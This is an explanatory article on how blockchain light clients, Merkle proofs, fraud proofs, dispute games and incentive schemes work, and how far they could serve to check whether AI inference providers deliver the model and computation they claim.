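# Light clients and fraud proofs for checking the outputs of untrusted AI inference providers

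## How light clients work and what an AI inference endpoint does

A light client is a program that lets someone use a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, without downloading all of it. It stores a short cryptographic summary of the data, requests the item it needs from another computer, and checks that item against the summary. The other computer can belong to a stranger, because a false item fails the check. Customers of AI companies have a similar problem. They send a prompt to an endpoint, the network address of a provider that runs the model for them, and receive text they cannot recompute themselves. This raises the question of whether they could check that text the way a light client checks an account balance.

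### Hashes and Merkle proofs

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 32 bytes. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. Someone who publishes a hash therefore fixes the data behind it without revealing it. Cryptographers call a short value that does this a commitment.

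Checking one record against a single hash of a large database requires the whole database. A Merkle tree removes this requirement by hashing in stages. For eight records, D1 to D8, the first stage hashes each record to give h1 to h8. The second stage hashes neighbouring pairs, so h12 is the hash of h1 and h2 written one after the other, and h34, h56 and h78 are made the same way. Two more stages give h1234 and h5678, and then a single value, the Merkle root.

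Suppose a client holds only the root and asks an untrusted server for the third record. The server sends D3 together with h4, h12 and h5678. The client then computes

1. h3 from D3,
2. h34 from h3 and h4,
3. h1234 from h12 and h34,
4. the root from h1234 and h5678,

and compares the result with the root it already holds. If the server altered D3, then h3 comes out different, and so does every value above it. The three extra hashes are the Merkle proof. Their order also fixes the position of the record, so the server cannot pass off D5 as D3. The proof grows only with the logarithm of the number of records, as Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin (2018), in *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs*, note. For a million records it takes about twenty hashes, or 640 bytes.

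A Merkle proof shows that an item belongs to the data behind a particular root, but not that the item is true or that the root is the right one. *Merkling in Ethereum* (Buterin, 2015) therefore starts from a root that the user already has reason to trust, for instance because enough trusted parties signed it.

### Headers, state roots and light clients

Blockchains store such roots in their block headers. The network adds transactions to the ledger in blocks, each with a short summary called a header. A Bitcoin header is 80 bytes long. Buterin lists its contents as the hash of the previous header, a timestamp, a difficulty value, a number that miners vary while searching for a valid block, and the Merkle root of the block's transactions. Since each header includes the hash of the one before, nobody can alter an old block without changing every header after it.

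A full node downloads all the data and re-executes every transaction. *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that introduced the currency, proposed a less demanding method called simplified payment verification. The user stores only the block headers, about 4.2 megabytes a year at one block every ten minutes, and requests a Merkle proof from the network that links a given payment to one of them. Nakamoto acknowledged that such a user "can't check the transaction for himself" and sees only that the network accepted it, which is reliable as long as honest nodes control the network. As a possible defence, Nakamoto suggested that nodes send alerts about invalid blocks, prompting the user's software to download the suspect block and check it.

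A light client can't use Bitcoin's headers to check how much money an account holds now. A Merkle proof can show that a block includes a payment, but not that the owner has left it unspent since. Ethereum, a later blockchain that also runs programs, addresses this by putting more roots in the header. One of them, the state root, is the root of a tree that holds the current balance, code and storage of every account. (Ethereum's variant of the tree has sixteen branches at each node, and an account's key spells out the path to it, but the principle is the same.) LambdaClass' *An introduction to Merkle Patricia Trie* explains that every node executes the transactions in a new block and then compares one root instead of every account. The state root therefore commits to the result of a computation, and full nodes that follow the rules all compute the same 32 bytes.

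A light client needs a trustworthy block header. According to the Ethereum project's page *Light clients*, every 1.1 days the protocol randomly picks 512 of the validators (the participants who vote on blocks) to sign recent headers. The client accepts a header if at least two thirds of the 512 have signed it.

Suppose a phone wallet needs an account's balance and can reach only a company's server. The wallet holds a signed header, which gives it the state root. It sends the server a request, defined in Ethereum's *EIP-1186*, that names the account and the block. The server returns four fields (the balance, a transaction counter, a hash of the account's code and a hash of its storage) along with the tree nodes on the path from the root to the account. The wallet hashes the account's address to find the correct path, encodes the four fields as a leaf, and computes the hashes up the path to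 the root. If the account holds 3 ether and the server reports 5, the leaf is wrong and the computed root does not match. The server can refuse to answer, but it cannot make a false balance pass without breaking the hash function. It can also prove that an account does not exist by sending the nodes down to the point where the path breaks off.

Buterin describes a more complex request, in which the client asks what would happen if it ran a given transaction. The server runs the transaction, records every piece of state that the transaction reads, and sends those pieces with their Merkle proofs. The client then reruns the transaction using only what it received. This is closer to what an AI provider's customer would want, because it checks a computation and not just a stored value. It is practical because a typical transaction reads a tiny part of the state.

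All of this assumes that the state root is correct. Light clients do not re-execute transactions, and Al-Bassam and colleagues point out that a dishonest majority of block producers could create money out of nothing without any light client noticing, while full nodes would reject the block immediately. Two kinds of evidence can address this problem. A fraud proof is a short piece of evidence that a claimed result breaks the agreed rules. Anyone can check it with little computation, but somebody must first do the full check and be willing to report the error. A validity proof is a cryptographic proof, supplied with the result, that the computation was correct.

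### One request through an inference endpoint

A language model consists of a very large set of fixed numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Running the model on an input is called inference. The steps below follow *Inside vLLM*, Gordic's account of a widely used open-source inference engine.

A request names a model and contains the user's text and some settings. An example on vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page requests at most 100 tokens from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a temperature of 0.7 and a seed of 42. For a chat, the server first merges the messages into a single text using the model's chat template, which inserts control markers where each speaker begins. The server may also add its own instructions, called a system prompt, at the front. Two models built from the same base model can use different markers, and according to Hugging Face's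 *Chat templates* guide, using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number.

The engine then runs the forward pass, turning every token into a list of numbers and sending these lists through the model's layers in order. Each layer is a series of operators: matrix multiplications with the weights, normalizations, and an attention step in which a softmax sets how much each position draws on earlier ones. The intermediate values from one run make up its trace. At the end, the model produces logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary.

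To choose a token, the engine divides each logit ℓ by the temperature T and converts the results into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(ℓ(i)/T) / Σ exp(ℓ(j)/T), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A temperature of 0.5 gives 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The engine then draws a token at random, using a sequence of pseudo-random numbers determined by the seed. One simple method is to divide the range from 0 to 1 among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities, then pick the token whose share contains the random number. A draw of 0.8 picks the second token at temperature 1 and the first token at temperature 0.5. The text differs from there on, even though the model and the random number are the same.

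Processing the prompt this way is called the prefill phase, which ends with the first new token. In the decode phase that follows, the engine adds one token at a time. It stores the attention data for earlier tokens in the KV cache, so each pass processes only the newest token, though it still has to read all the model's weights. Decoding stops when the model emits an end marker, the text contains a stop phrase the user specified, or the text reaches the length limit.

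The engine serves many users together because reading billions of weights to produce one token for one user would be wasteful. At every step, a scheduler selects new and ongoing requests, and the engine joins their tokens into one long sequence, with masks that stop any request from attending to another's text. The batch a request runs in therefore changes from step to step. This can change how the arithmetic rounds, and so change the request's result, even though the result should mathematically be the same in any batch. vLLM's *Reproducibility* page states that the engine does not guarantee reproducible results by default. With the right settings it does, but only on the same hardware and the same version of the software.

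Inference engines also take legitimate shortcuts. They reuse cached attention data when two prompts begin with the same text. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The standard rule for accepting drafted tokens leaves the large model's output distribution unchanged.

### How a provider can depart from what it sells

The customer sees only the text and a few figures such as token counts, not these steps. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term model substitution for a provider covertly running a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. The term covers smaller models and more heavily quantized ones, whose weights are rounded to fewer bits. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for validity proofs of commercial model outputs, lists more ways to save money. The table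 adds changes in sampling and ordinary mistakes.

| Departure | What happens behind the endpoint |
|---|---|
| Substitution by another model | A smaller, older or distilled model answers under the advertised name |
| Quantization | The advertised model runs with, say, 4-bit weights where the customer expects 16-bit |
| Skipped computation | The engine leaves out layers, or accepts draft tokens that the large model never checked |
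| Truncated context | The server drops earlier turns or part of a long prompt |
| Changed prompt | The server uses another template or hidden system prompt, or asks for less reasoning |
| Changed sampling | The server ignores the requested temperature, or adds penalties and cut-offs |
| Cached answer | The customer gets a stored reply to the same or a similar earlier request |
| Plain bug | Control markers are missing or doubled, or a setting is wrong |

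A provider can cheat on only some requests, for example by sending one in ten to a cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, stress that no single response would reveal this. The endpoint may also have no model of its own. *AgentProv* (2026) includes the possibility of a wrapper that passes requests on to an open-weight model (one whose weights are public). Quantization is harder to classify. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, treat it as a way to cheat while keeping the same weights, but some providers state openly that they serve 4-bit versions, and then the customer has no grounds for complaint.

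Many other departures involve no deceit. Of the 37 endpoints that Mei and colleagues examined, ten served 4-bit weights, documented a system prompt of their own or ignored the temperature setting. The same group had earlier found that a model developer's own endpoint applied a penalty for reusing tokens. An unexpected answer is therefore weak evidence of fraud. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study of unofficial resellers, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say that a difference in behaviour shows that an endpoint does not match the official service, but does not identify the cause or the model behind it.

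A wallet checks a balance against a state root that it has reason to trust, and full nodes have already repeated the computation behind that root. The customer of an AI inference endpoint has only the name of a model to start from. No network routinely re-runs the customer's request, and a party that wanted to (a re-executor) would need the weights, the exact input including any hidden prompt, and suitable hardware. Applying the light-client pattern to AI outputs would therefore require equivalents of the state root and the full nodes.

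## What fraud-proof theory guarantees and what it assumes

Al-Bassam and colleagues designed a way for a full node to prove to a light client that a state root is false, using a few kilobytes of evidence. Cryptographers had already worked on a similar problem in cloud computing, where a customer gives the same job to two servers and wants to know which one returned a wrong result. Both approaches use the fact that a long computation with a wrong result contains at least one wrong step, and that even a weak machine can check a single step.

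### Checking one segment of a block

Al-Bassam and colleagues describe a blockchain as a state S, which holds the contents of every account, and a function that applies one transaction t to it:

transition(S, t) = S′, or an error if t breaks the rules.

To check a block, a full node needs the whole state, and time in proportion to the number of transactions. A light client has neither, so the designers added a second function that works on state roots:

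rootTransition(R, t, w) = R′, or an error.

Here R is the state root before the transaction and w is the state witness, which consists of the entries that the transaction reads or changes and their Merkle proofs, much as in the request that Buterin described. Suppose Alice pays Bob 2 ether. The client first checks their two entries against R. It then subtracts 2 from Alice's balance, adds 2 to Bob's, and recomputes the hashes up the tree, using the same neighbouring hashes as before. The value at the top is R′, the root of the whole new state, which the client has computed from two entries and a few dozen hashes.

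The block producer also has to publish intermediate state roots among the transactions, for example one after every ten. These divide the block into short segments. The first segment starts from the previous block's state root, and the last ends at the state root in the new header. If the final root is wrong, at least one segment does not lead correctly from its starting root to its end root, and a full node that has re-executed the block can identify which.

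Its fraud proof contains the pieces of block data that cover this segment, Merkle proofs for those pieces, and the state witnesses for the transactions. The light client checks that

1. the proof refers to a block header it has stored,
2. each piece of data sits at the stated position under the data root in that header,
3. the pieces form a complete segment, with a starting root, some transactions and an end root,
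4. applying the transactions to the starting root does not produce the published end root.

If all four conditions hold, the client permanently rejects the block. Earlier proposals tried to define a separate kind of fraud proof for every rule a block might break, but this single kind covers them all because any violation results in a wrong transition.

In laptop tests with ten transactions per segment, producing a fraud proof for a 1 MB block took just under a second, including the time to verify the block, while checking the proof took 1.5 milliseconds. The proof was about 14 KB long, and almost as long for a block a quarter of the size, because a larger block adds only a few hashes to each Merkle proof.

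A client that receives a valid fraud proof does not need to trust the sender, because a false accusation fails the check. A client that receives no proof can conclude that the block is valid only if an honest full node has checked it and could have reached the client in time. Al-Bassam and colleagues therefore assume that at least one honest full node is online and will produce proofs, that every light client is connected to an honest full node, and that network delay has a known upper limit. Under these assumptions, keeping invalid transactions out does not require an honest majority of block producers. An honest majority is still needed to prevent double spending, in which a majority rewrites recent history to undo valid payments.

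### Withheld data and random sampling

A dishonest block producer can get around fraud proofs by publishing a header and withholding part of the block's data. Full nodes then cannot re-execute the transactions, so they cannot build a proof. Withholding a few bytes is enough to hide an invalid transaction. Full nodes also cannot prove that data are missing, because the producer can release them as soon as somebody complains. If the producer releases them much later, the network has to undo everything built on the invalid block.

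The remedy starts with an erasure code, which adds redundant data so that anyone can restore missing pieces from the rest. The design uses Reed-Solomon codes, which treat data as points on a curve. For example, the numbers 3 and 5 can be the heights of a straight line at positions 0 and 1. The line reaches 7 and 9 at positions 2 and 3, and any two of the four values determine the other two. In general, the code extends k pieces of data, called shares, to 2k shares, and any k of these restore the rest. To hide even one share, a producer has to withhold more than half of the 2k shares.

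The producer could still compute the extra shares wrongly, and proving this would take as much data as the original block. The designers therefore arrange the shares in a k × k square and extend it in both directions to 2k × 2k, so that a fraud proof about the encoding needs only one row or column. But the producer can now hide data by withholding a smaller fraction of the shares. To hide one share, the producer must withhold at least k + 1 shares in its row, since otherwise anyone could restore the row. The same applies to the column of each withheld share, so the producer must withhold at least (k + 1)² of the 4k² shares, which is close to a quarter when k is large.

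A light client requests shares at random positions, checks each one with a Merkle proof, and accepts the block only if all of them arrive. If a quarter of the shares are missing, each request has a three-quarters chance of finding a share that is there. The probability that s requests reveal the gap is

P = 1 − (3/4)^s, so for s = 15, P = 1 − 0.013 = 98.7%.

Al-Bassam and colleagues give a probability of more than 99% for 15 requests. This is correct for k = 32, where the producer has to withhold 26.6% of the shares, but slightly too high for large squares. Thirty requests raise the probability to 99.98%. For a 1 MB block, the client downloads about 5.5 KB for 15 answers, plus about 4 KB for the row and column roots.

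The clients also pass their samples to full nodes, which can rebuild the block once they have enough shares together. With a square of 128 × 128 shares and ten samples per client, the network needs 2,258 clients for a 99% chance of recovering the whole block. A producer can still deceive the first clients that ask, by answering requests until one more share would make the block recoverable. If requests arrived anonymously and in random order, the producer could not target particular clients.

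Validity proofs would make fraud proofs about transactions unnecessary, but clients would still have to check that the data are available. Even if a block is correct, someone without its data cannot construct Merkle proofs for the accounts it changed, and the owners of those accounts could permanently lose access.

### Two servers and a referee

The light client depends on a block producer who publishes intermediate roots in advance. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a protocol for cloud customers in which nobody has to publish anything unless there is a dispute. The client gives the same program and input to several servers, and it is sure to identify the correct answer as long as at least one of them is honest. The protocol needs only a collision-resistant hash function, such as SHA-256, and the number of rounds grows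 logarithmically with the computation's length. The paper also describes a prototype, Quin, which handled ordinary Windows programs and ran on commercial clouds.

*Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea of a weak verifier checking several provers, one of them honest, to earlier work by Feige and colleagues. It says such protocols are simpler and much more efficient than those for a single untrusted prover. They also need only one honest prover, whereas a majority vote gives the right answer only if most provers are honest.

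*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains the method in terms of program states. For an ordinary program, the state after a step is the contents of the processor's registers and memory. If two servers start from the same state and finish in different ones, their runs must diverge somewhere. Each server commits to its states by computing a Merkle root for each, and a binary search over these commitments finds a step where the runs diverge. The referee, which can be the client itself, then runs that one step.

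Suppose a computation has 1,024 steps. The servers agree on state 0, the input, and disagree on state 1,024, the result. One of them deviated from the program at step 701, but the referee doesn't know this. In each round, the referee asks both servers for their commitments to the state in the middle of the disputed interval. If the commitments match, the referee searches the later half next. Otherwise, it searches the earlier half.

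| Round | State compared | Commitments | Interval that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | match | 512 to 1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | differ | 512 to 768 |
| 3 | 640 | match | 640 to 768 |
| 4 | 704 | differ | 640 to 704 |
| 5 | 672 | match | 672 to 704 |
| 6 | 688 | match | 688 to 704 |
| 7 | 696 | match | 696 to 704 |
| 8 | 700 | match | 700 to 704 |
| 9 | 702 | differ | 700 to 702 |
| 10 | 701 | differ | 700 to 701 |

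After ten rounds, the servers agree on state 700 and disagree on state 701. The referee requests the parts of state 700 that the next step reads, checks them with Merkle proofs against the root both servers accepted, runs the step, and compares the result with the two claims. The light client makes nearly the same check on one segment of a block. A computation of a billion steps would need 30 rounds, and the referee would still run only one step.

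The servers can use fewer rounds if they send more commitments in each. With eight-way splits, the first round compares states 128, 256 and so on, and narrows the dispute to states 640–768. The next three rounds narrow it to 688–704, 700–702 and 700–701. This takes four rounds instead of ten, but each server sends 22 intermediate commitments instead of 10. In general, a computation of t steps with c-way splits takes log t / log c rounds, rounded up. Using fewer rounds helps when each round is slow, for instance because every message must wait to be included on a blockchain.

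An honest server cannot lose this game. At the end, both servers have accepted the same starting state, and the honest server has computed it correctly. A deterministic step has only one correct result, so the honest server's next state is also correct, and the different state the other server committed to is wrong. The dishonest server cannot change its earlier claims partway through, because it has committed to them. It could win only by finding different states with the same hash. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) notes that two such collisions in a row would be enough to make the referee reject a justified challenge.

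The guarantee fails if no server is honest. Two servers that return the same wrong answer cause no dispute. Arun and colleagues point out that if several dishonest servers return different wrong answers, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the last one's result. The method also takes at least twice as much computation as running the program once, because at least two servers have to run all of it.

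### Bonds and challenge windows

Teutsch and Reitwießner arrived at the same game independently and adapted it to Ethereum as Truebit. Long computations are impractical on Ethereum itself because every miner has to repeat them. In Truebit, one party, the solver, does the computation elsewhere and posts the result. Anyone who disagrees can start a dispute game, which Ethereum's miners referee by recording the commitments, enforcing the deadlines and running the final step. A player who misses a deadline loses immediately.

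Their paper illustrates the game with matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's running time. The solver claims that A × B = C. The challenger names one entry of C as wrong and publishes the running totals of the products that should add up to it. If the row of A is (1, 2, 3) and the column of B is (4, 5, 6), the totals are 0, 4, 14 and 32. A solver who had claimed 30 must find a mistake in one of these additions, and there is none. If the solver had correctly claimed 32, a challenger who insisted on 33 would have to publish a false total, as in 0, 4, 14 and 33. The solver would point to the last addition, and the referee would check that 3 × 6 is 18 and 14 + 18 is 32. Either way, the referee does one multiplication and one addition.

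Truebit's participants are anonymous and have no reputation to lose, so solvers and challengers must each put down a deposit. It has to be large enough to pay for a dispute game and to deter people from guessing answers or raising false alarms. The Truebit paper also treats it as unrealistic to count on an honest volunteer who checks everything for free. Truebit therefore makes solvers submit a wrong answer now and then, and offers a large prize to whoever reports it.

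Optimistic rollups apply the same game to whole blockchains. A rollup executes transactions away from a main chain such as Ethereum and posts the results there. An optimistic rollup posts them without a validity proof, and they become final unless someone disputes them within a challenge window. *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) explains that an executor loses money if its result turns out to be wrong, that the successful challenger earns a reward, and that one honest validator is enough to keep the executor honest. People who re-execute the transactions themselves have less reason to wait for the window to close. They know how any dispute would have to end, because the main chain has already fixed the transaction order and the rollup's virtual machine is deterministic.

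On Arbitrum, one of the largest rollups, validators post claims about the state and others have seven days to challenge them, according to Felten and Jordan (2023), in *BOLD, Permissionless Validation for Arbitrum Chains*. For years, only validators on an approved list could take part. Arbitrum's *BoLD economics of disputes* acknowledged that these validators could have colluded to confirm a false state, leaving users to depend on a security council to step in. The Block's *Offchain Labs releases Arbitrum BoLD protocol on mainnet for 'permissionless validation'* (2025) reported the launch on February 12, 2025 of BoLD, a new protocol that lets anyone validate.

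Letting anyone join the dispute game creates a risk of delay attacks. An attacker willing to lose many bonds can start one dispute after another, and under older rules the chain had to resolve them one by one before it could confirm anything. Arbitrum's *A gentle introduction* puts BoLD's challenge period at about 6.4 days and states that even a disputed claim is settled within two periods, or just under 13 days.

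The week allowed for a dispute is much longer than the honest side's moves require. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that the honest side of a BoLD dispute needs at most about 60 transactions, which would take twelve minutes at one per block, while a week of Ethereum contains about 50,000 blocks. The rest of the week leaves time for re-execution and the opponent's replies, but its main purpose is to protect against censorship, in which an attacker pays block producers to leave out the honest party's moves. The same paper estimates that an attacker could steal around $10 billion in assets with one false claim, which would justify a large budget for bribes.

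Optimism, another large rollup, gives each side a chess clock. Its *Fault Dispute Game* sets a maximum total time for each side, after which that side can no longer reply. *The Game's Afoot*, also from Optimism, explains that once the sides have narrowed the dispute to a single instruction, a contract on Ethereum computes T(s, i) → s′, where s is the agreed state, i is the input to the instruction and s′ is the state that follows. The contract imitates a simple type of processor called MIPS and runs only that instruction.

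Each move in such a game requires a bond. Base, a rollup with a similar dispute game, prices its bonds in gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures computation. According to Base's *Bond Incentives*, bonds start at 400,000 gas, about twice the cost of replying to the first claim, and rise to 300 million gas deeper in the game. At the fixed gas price Base assumes, the first move requires 0.08 ether and the most expensive requires 60 ether. A frivolous challenge therefore becomes more expensive as the game continues, but an honest challenger also needs enough capital to finish it.

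### Six assumptions

These systems differ in who acts as referee and what a cheater can lose, but their guarantees depend on the same six assumptions.

1. All parties agree on a commitment to the program and its input. Without one, two servers can honestly run different programs, and the dispute game has no common starting point. The source code of an Optimism contract on Etherscan, a site that displays Ethereum data, stores the starting state of the program as a constant. In Base's *Fault Proof*, the program also receives a commitment to all of the rollup's inputs.

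2. Each step has exactly one correct result. If honest machines can round the same sum differently, they produce different hashes, and the referee may condemn an honest party. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding*, consider ordinary dispute games unusable for approximate arithmetic for this reason. Designers of dispute games for neural networks either fix the order of the operations, as Arun and colleagues do, or allow a tolerance.

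3. The data are available. Whoever wants to check a result must be able to obtain the program, the input and any starting state. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, give the example of a prediction market that pays out according to a newspaper headline, which fits on a blockchain. If the outcome depends on analysing an image, the data are too large, and an outside service has to supply them in a form that the parties can authenticate.

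4. At least one honest re-executor is able and willing to check. This party needs the hardware to repeat the computation, a reason to do so, the money for a bond, and a way to get its challenge to the referee. One such party is enough, however many dishonest ones there are.

5. The referee can run one step. This is easy for a processor instruction, but a single operator in a language model can be a huge matrix multiplication. Allen and colleagues judge that a referee who has to run whole operators is not directly suitable for a blockchain. Splitting the operators into processor instructions makes each step small enough, but every write to memory then requires updating a Merkle tree, which they consider too slow for large models.

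6. There is time to reverse a bad result. A rollup can hold back withdrawals to the main chain until the challenge window has closed, so a successful challenge cancels a false claim before the money leaves. If somebody has already acted on the result, a fraud proof can still identify the cheat and cost them their bond, but it cannot undo what followed.

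## Where the analogy fails even if inference were deterministic

The Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* argues that checking AI inference has "the same shape" as the problem rollups already solve: spot checks expose cheating with some adjustable probability, and a real penalty deters any provider that cares about money. The foundation promotes a rollup, so it has an interest in the comparison, but part of the comparison holds. If every honest run of a model gave identical bits for the same weights, input and seed, two providers who disagreed about an answer could play a dispute game, and the honest one would win. The remaining difficulty is who would have the data, motive and time to start that game.

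### Looking up a balance and computing an answer

Every full node has computed a wallet's balance before the wallet requests it, because the node needs the current state to process the next block, and all wallets can check their balances against the same state root. Allen and colleagues treat this agreement among many nodes on one state as the feature that distinguishes blockchains from other trusted computers. A model's answer doesn't exist until the customer sends the prompt, and nobody else needs it for their own work, so the customer has no agreed root to fetch beforehand.

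A provider can hash its answer and post the hash on a blockchain, but this proves only that it gave that answer. If the provider also committed to the weights, the input and the settings, a dispute could start from that commitment, but someone would still have to check the answer against it.

The closest a light client comes to checking an inference is rerunning a transaction, as Buterin described. This works because a transaction needs only a few pieces of state, whereas an ordinary language model uses all its weights for every token. *Don't Trust, Verify* (2024), an overview by a partner at the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, puts the memory needed for Llama2-70B at more than 140 GB. Checking one answer this way would require the whole model, and a customer who could run that would hardly need the provider.

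Re-execution also costs more here because rerunning a query benefits only the user who sent it, whereas everyone who uses a chain benefits when a full node checks a block. *Don't Trust, Verify* calculates that if ten watchers in an inference network rerun every query, users would have to pay more than ten times the cost of the inference. Anyone who has the finished text can run it through the model in one pass, which is cheaper than generating it token by token, but they still need all the weights and suitable hardware.

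One proposed substitute for the missing root is a receipt in which the provider signs the request, the name of the model and the answer, so that it cannot later deny having given that answer. Song objects that the receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. A provider that secretly ran a smaller model would still sign a receipt naming the larger one. The receipt becomes useful evidence when somebody re-executes the request and gets a different answer, and if inference were deterministic, one mismatch would be enough.

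### Private prompts and closed weights

Rollups publish their inputs so that anyone can repeat the computation. AI customers and providers may not want to do this, because prompts may contain medical records or unreleased source code, and the provider may regard the weights as its most valuable property. Light clients use random sampling to check data availability, but this doesn't help because it confirms that data are public, and both parties want to keep theirs private.

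Song points out that the customer of a closed-weight model never has everything needed for re-execution, which includes the weights, the full input and the sampling seed. Customers know their own prompts, but not the system prompt, the template or any hidden reasoning. Even if both sides were willing to take part in a dispute, it would end with a referee running one step, and the referee would have to see that step's inputs. In a matrix multiplication, these include some of the weights and activations, which a referee on a public blockchain would reveal to everyone.

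Customers have the prompt and a reason to challenge wrong results, but Zhang and Wang (2024) note in *Proof of Sampling* that customers find such results hard to recognise when a server uses a similar but weaker model. Customers also lack the hardware to check. With an open-weight model, they could send the same request to a second provider, but that means paying for another inference and showing the prompt to another party. If only the owner runs a closed-weight model, there is no independent second provider.

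Approved auditors could get access that the public does not have. In *EigenAI* (2026), a randomly chosen committee re-executes a disputed request inside enclaves, protected areas of a processor that can attest which program they run. The committee compares its output with the operator's byte by byte, and a supermajority, for example two thirds, must agree. Such auditors could keep prompts and weights from becoming public. However, the customer would have to trust the approved auditors and the makers of the enclaves, whereas any honest party can submit a fraud proof. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) warns that a designated group of watchers becomes a central point of failure, vulnerable to bribery and network attacks.

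### The verifier's dilemma

Even with public prompts and open weights, someone would still need a reason to check the outputs. *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015) introduced the term "verifier's dilemma" for miners who do better by accepting blocks unchecked when validating them takes a lot of computation. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in rollups, where the people who check claims earn nothing as long as every claim is correct. A post on Ethereum's research forum, *Great post from Ed Felten on why verifiers are hard*, compares this to paying police per crime solved, which it says would leave no police.

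*Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators* (Mamageishvili and Felten, 2023) models this as a game between a party that makes a claim and a party that may check it. In the table below, the provider makes the claim. C is the cost of checking, R is the provider's deposit (which goes to a successful checker), U is the provider's gain from an undetected cheat, and L is the checker's loss from one.

| | Provider cheats | Provider is honest |
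|---|---|---|
| Checker checks | Checker R − C, provider −R | Checker −C, provider 0 |
| Checker does not check | Checker −L, provider U | Checker 0, provider 0 |

If the checker always checks, the provider never cheats. Checking is then a waste of money, so the checker stops, and cheating pays again. The only equilibrium is one in which both sides act at random. Let π be the probability that the provider cheats and α the probability that the checker checks. Each side is indifferent between its two options when

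πR − C = −πL, so π = C/(R + L), and

−αR + (1 − α)U = 0, so α = U/(R + U).

For a rollup, Mamageishvili and Felten assume a checking cost of $1, a deposit of $1 million, a loss of $100,000 and a prize of $1 billion. The checker then checks 99.9% of the time, and a false claim succeeds about once in a billion claims. For a single AI answer, suppose instead that re-execution costs $0.001, cheating gains $0.002, the deposit is $1 and the checker has nothing else to lose. The provider then cheats on one request in a thousand, but the checker checks only 0.2% of requests, so nearly every cheat succeeds. A deposit of $100 would reduce cheating to one request in 100,000, but checking would also fall, to one in 50,000.

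Cheating is rare in both of these cases, but the checker's expected profit in this example is zero, and the model leaves out the cost of setting up a checking machine. For a large language model, that machine is expensive, and nobody would buy it without expecting a profit. Adding more checkers doesn't solve the problem either. Mamageishvili and Felten find that as the number of checkers grows, the chance that at least one of them checks stays the same, while false claims become more frequent because the checkers share the reward.

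*It Takes Two* (2024) presents the dilemma as a theorem that no incentive scheme has an equilibrium in which provers and verifiers all act honestly all the time. For schemes that pay for detected fraud, the argument is that as cheating approaches zero, no limited reward for catching a cheat can cover the cost of looking for one. Rollups also have some checkers with their own reasons to check, such as applications and liquidity providers with money at stake, as *Accountable Safety for Rollups* notes, but nobody has a comparable stake in a stranger's chat answer.

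### Paying for checks whether or not anyone cheats

Schemes that pay validators to check, or penalize them for not checking, avoid this problem. *opML* (Conway, So et al., 2024), a dispute system for machine learning, uses an "attention challenge". The provider first posts a hash of its address and the result together, without revealing the result. Each validator computes the result, hashes it with its own address, and must respond if the hash falls below a threshold. A validator cannot know whether it must respond without doing the computation, and it is fined if it wrongly stays silent. Checking is financially worthwhile if the fine times the chance of having to respond exceeds the cost of the computation.

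For an inference that costs $0.001, Conway and colleagues suggest a 0.1% chance of having to respond and a deposit of $1. They estimate the extra cost at $0.002 per request, twice the cost of the inference. Each validator spends another $0.001 repeating the inference.

An operator can also collect several rewards for one computation by registering under several names. Anchuri and colleagues calculate that on Arbitrum's main chain, where each extra identity costs $0.91 an hour, a simple reward scheme can support at most two operators who execute the transactions independently. To earn a reward, each identity must prove that it knows a list of intermediate values from the execution, and making that list sixteen times longer raises the maximum to 29 operators.

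Proof of Sampling, the protocol by Zhang and Wang, checks only a random fraction of requests. In the version for AI inference,

1. the customer sends a signed request to a randomly chosen server, A, which returns a signed answer,
2. with probability p, the protocol selects a second server, B, and the customer sends it the same request,
3. if the two answers have the same hash, both servers receive the normal fee R,
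4. if the hashes differ, the nodes of the network vote on who was dishonest, and a dishonest server loses S.

This answers the verifier's dilemma directly. B earns its fee even if A was honest, and if B merely guesses, its answer won't match and it risks the penalty. Cheating saves A the computing cost C. It costs A both the fee and the penalty if an audit takes place and B is independent. If a share r of the servers collude with A, honesty therefore pays when

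p(1 − r)(R + S) > C, or p > C/((1 − r)(R + S)).

If computing an answer costs $0.001, the fee is $0.002, the penalty is $1 and 10% of servers collude, the probability p of checking a request must exceed 0.11%, or about one request in 900, to make cheating unprofitable. Honest checking at that rate would add very little to the price.

The protocol assumes that the whole network knows the model and the input, and in a dispute the servers broadcast the customer's prompt. It also requires a two-thirds vote, so it depends on an honest supermajority, whereas a fraud proof needs only one honest challenger. The nodes would have to run the model themselves to know which server was right.

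The formula also assumes that a cheat can gain no more than the fee. Someone who can profit from the effects of a false answer, for example by misleading a program that trades shares, may gain far more. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) found that random mandatory checks for rollups save only a little compared with checking everything. The savings depend on how large the possible gain is relative to the penalty.

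### How large the penalty has to be

A similar calculation applies to any provider that faces random audits. Let g be its gain from cheating on one request, a the share of requests audited, d the probability that an audit detects a cheat, and F the penalty. If customers pay on delivery, a cheating provider always keeps g and loses F with probability a × d. Cheating loses money on average when

a × d × F > g, or F > g/(a × d).

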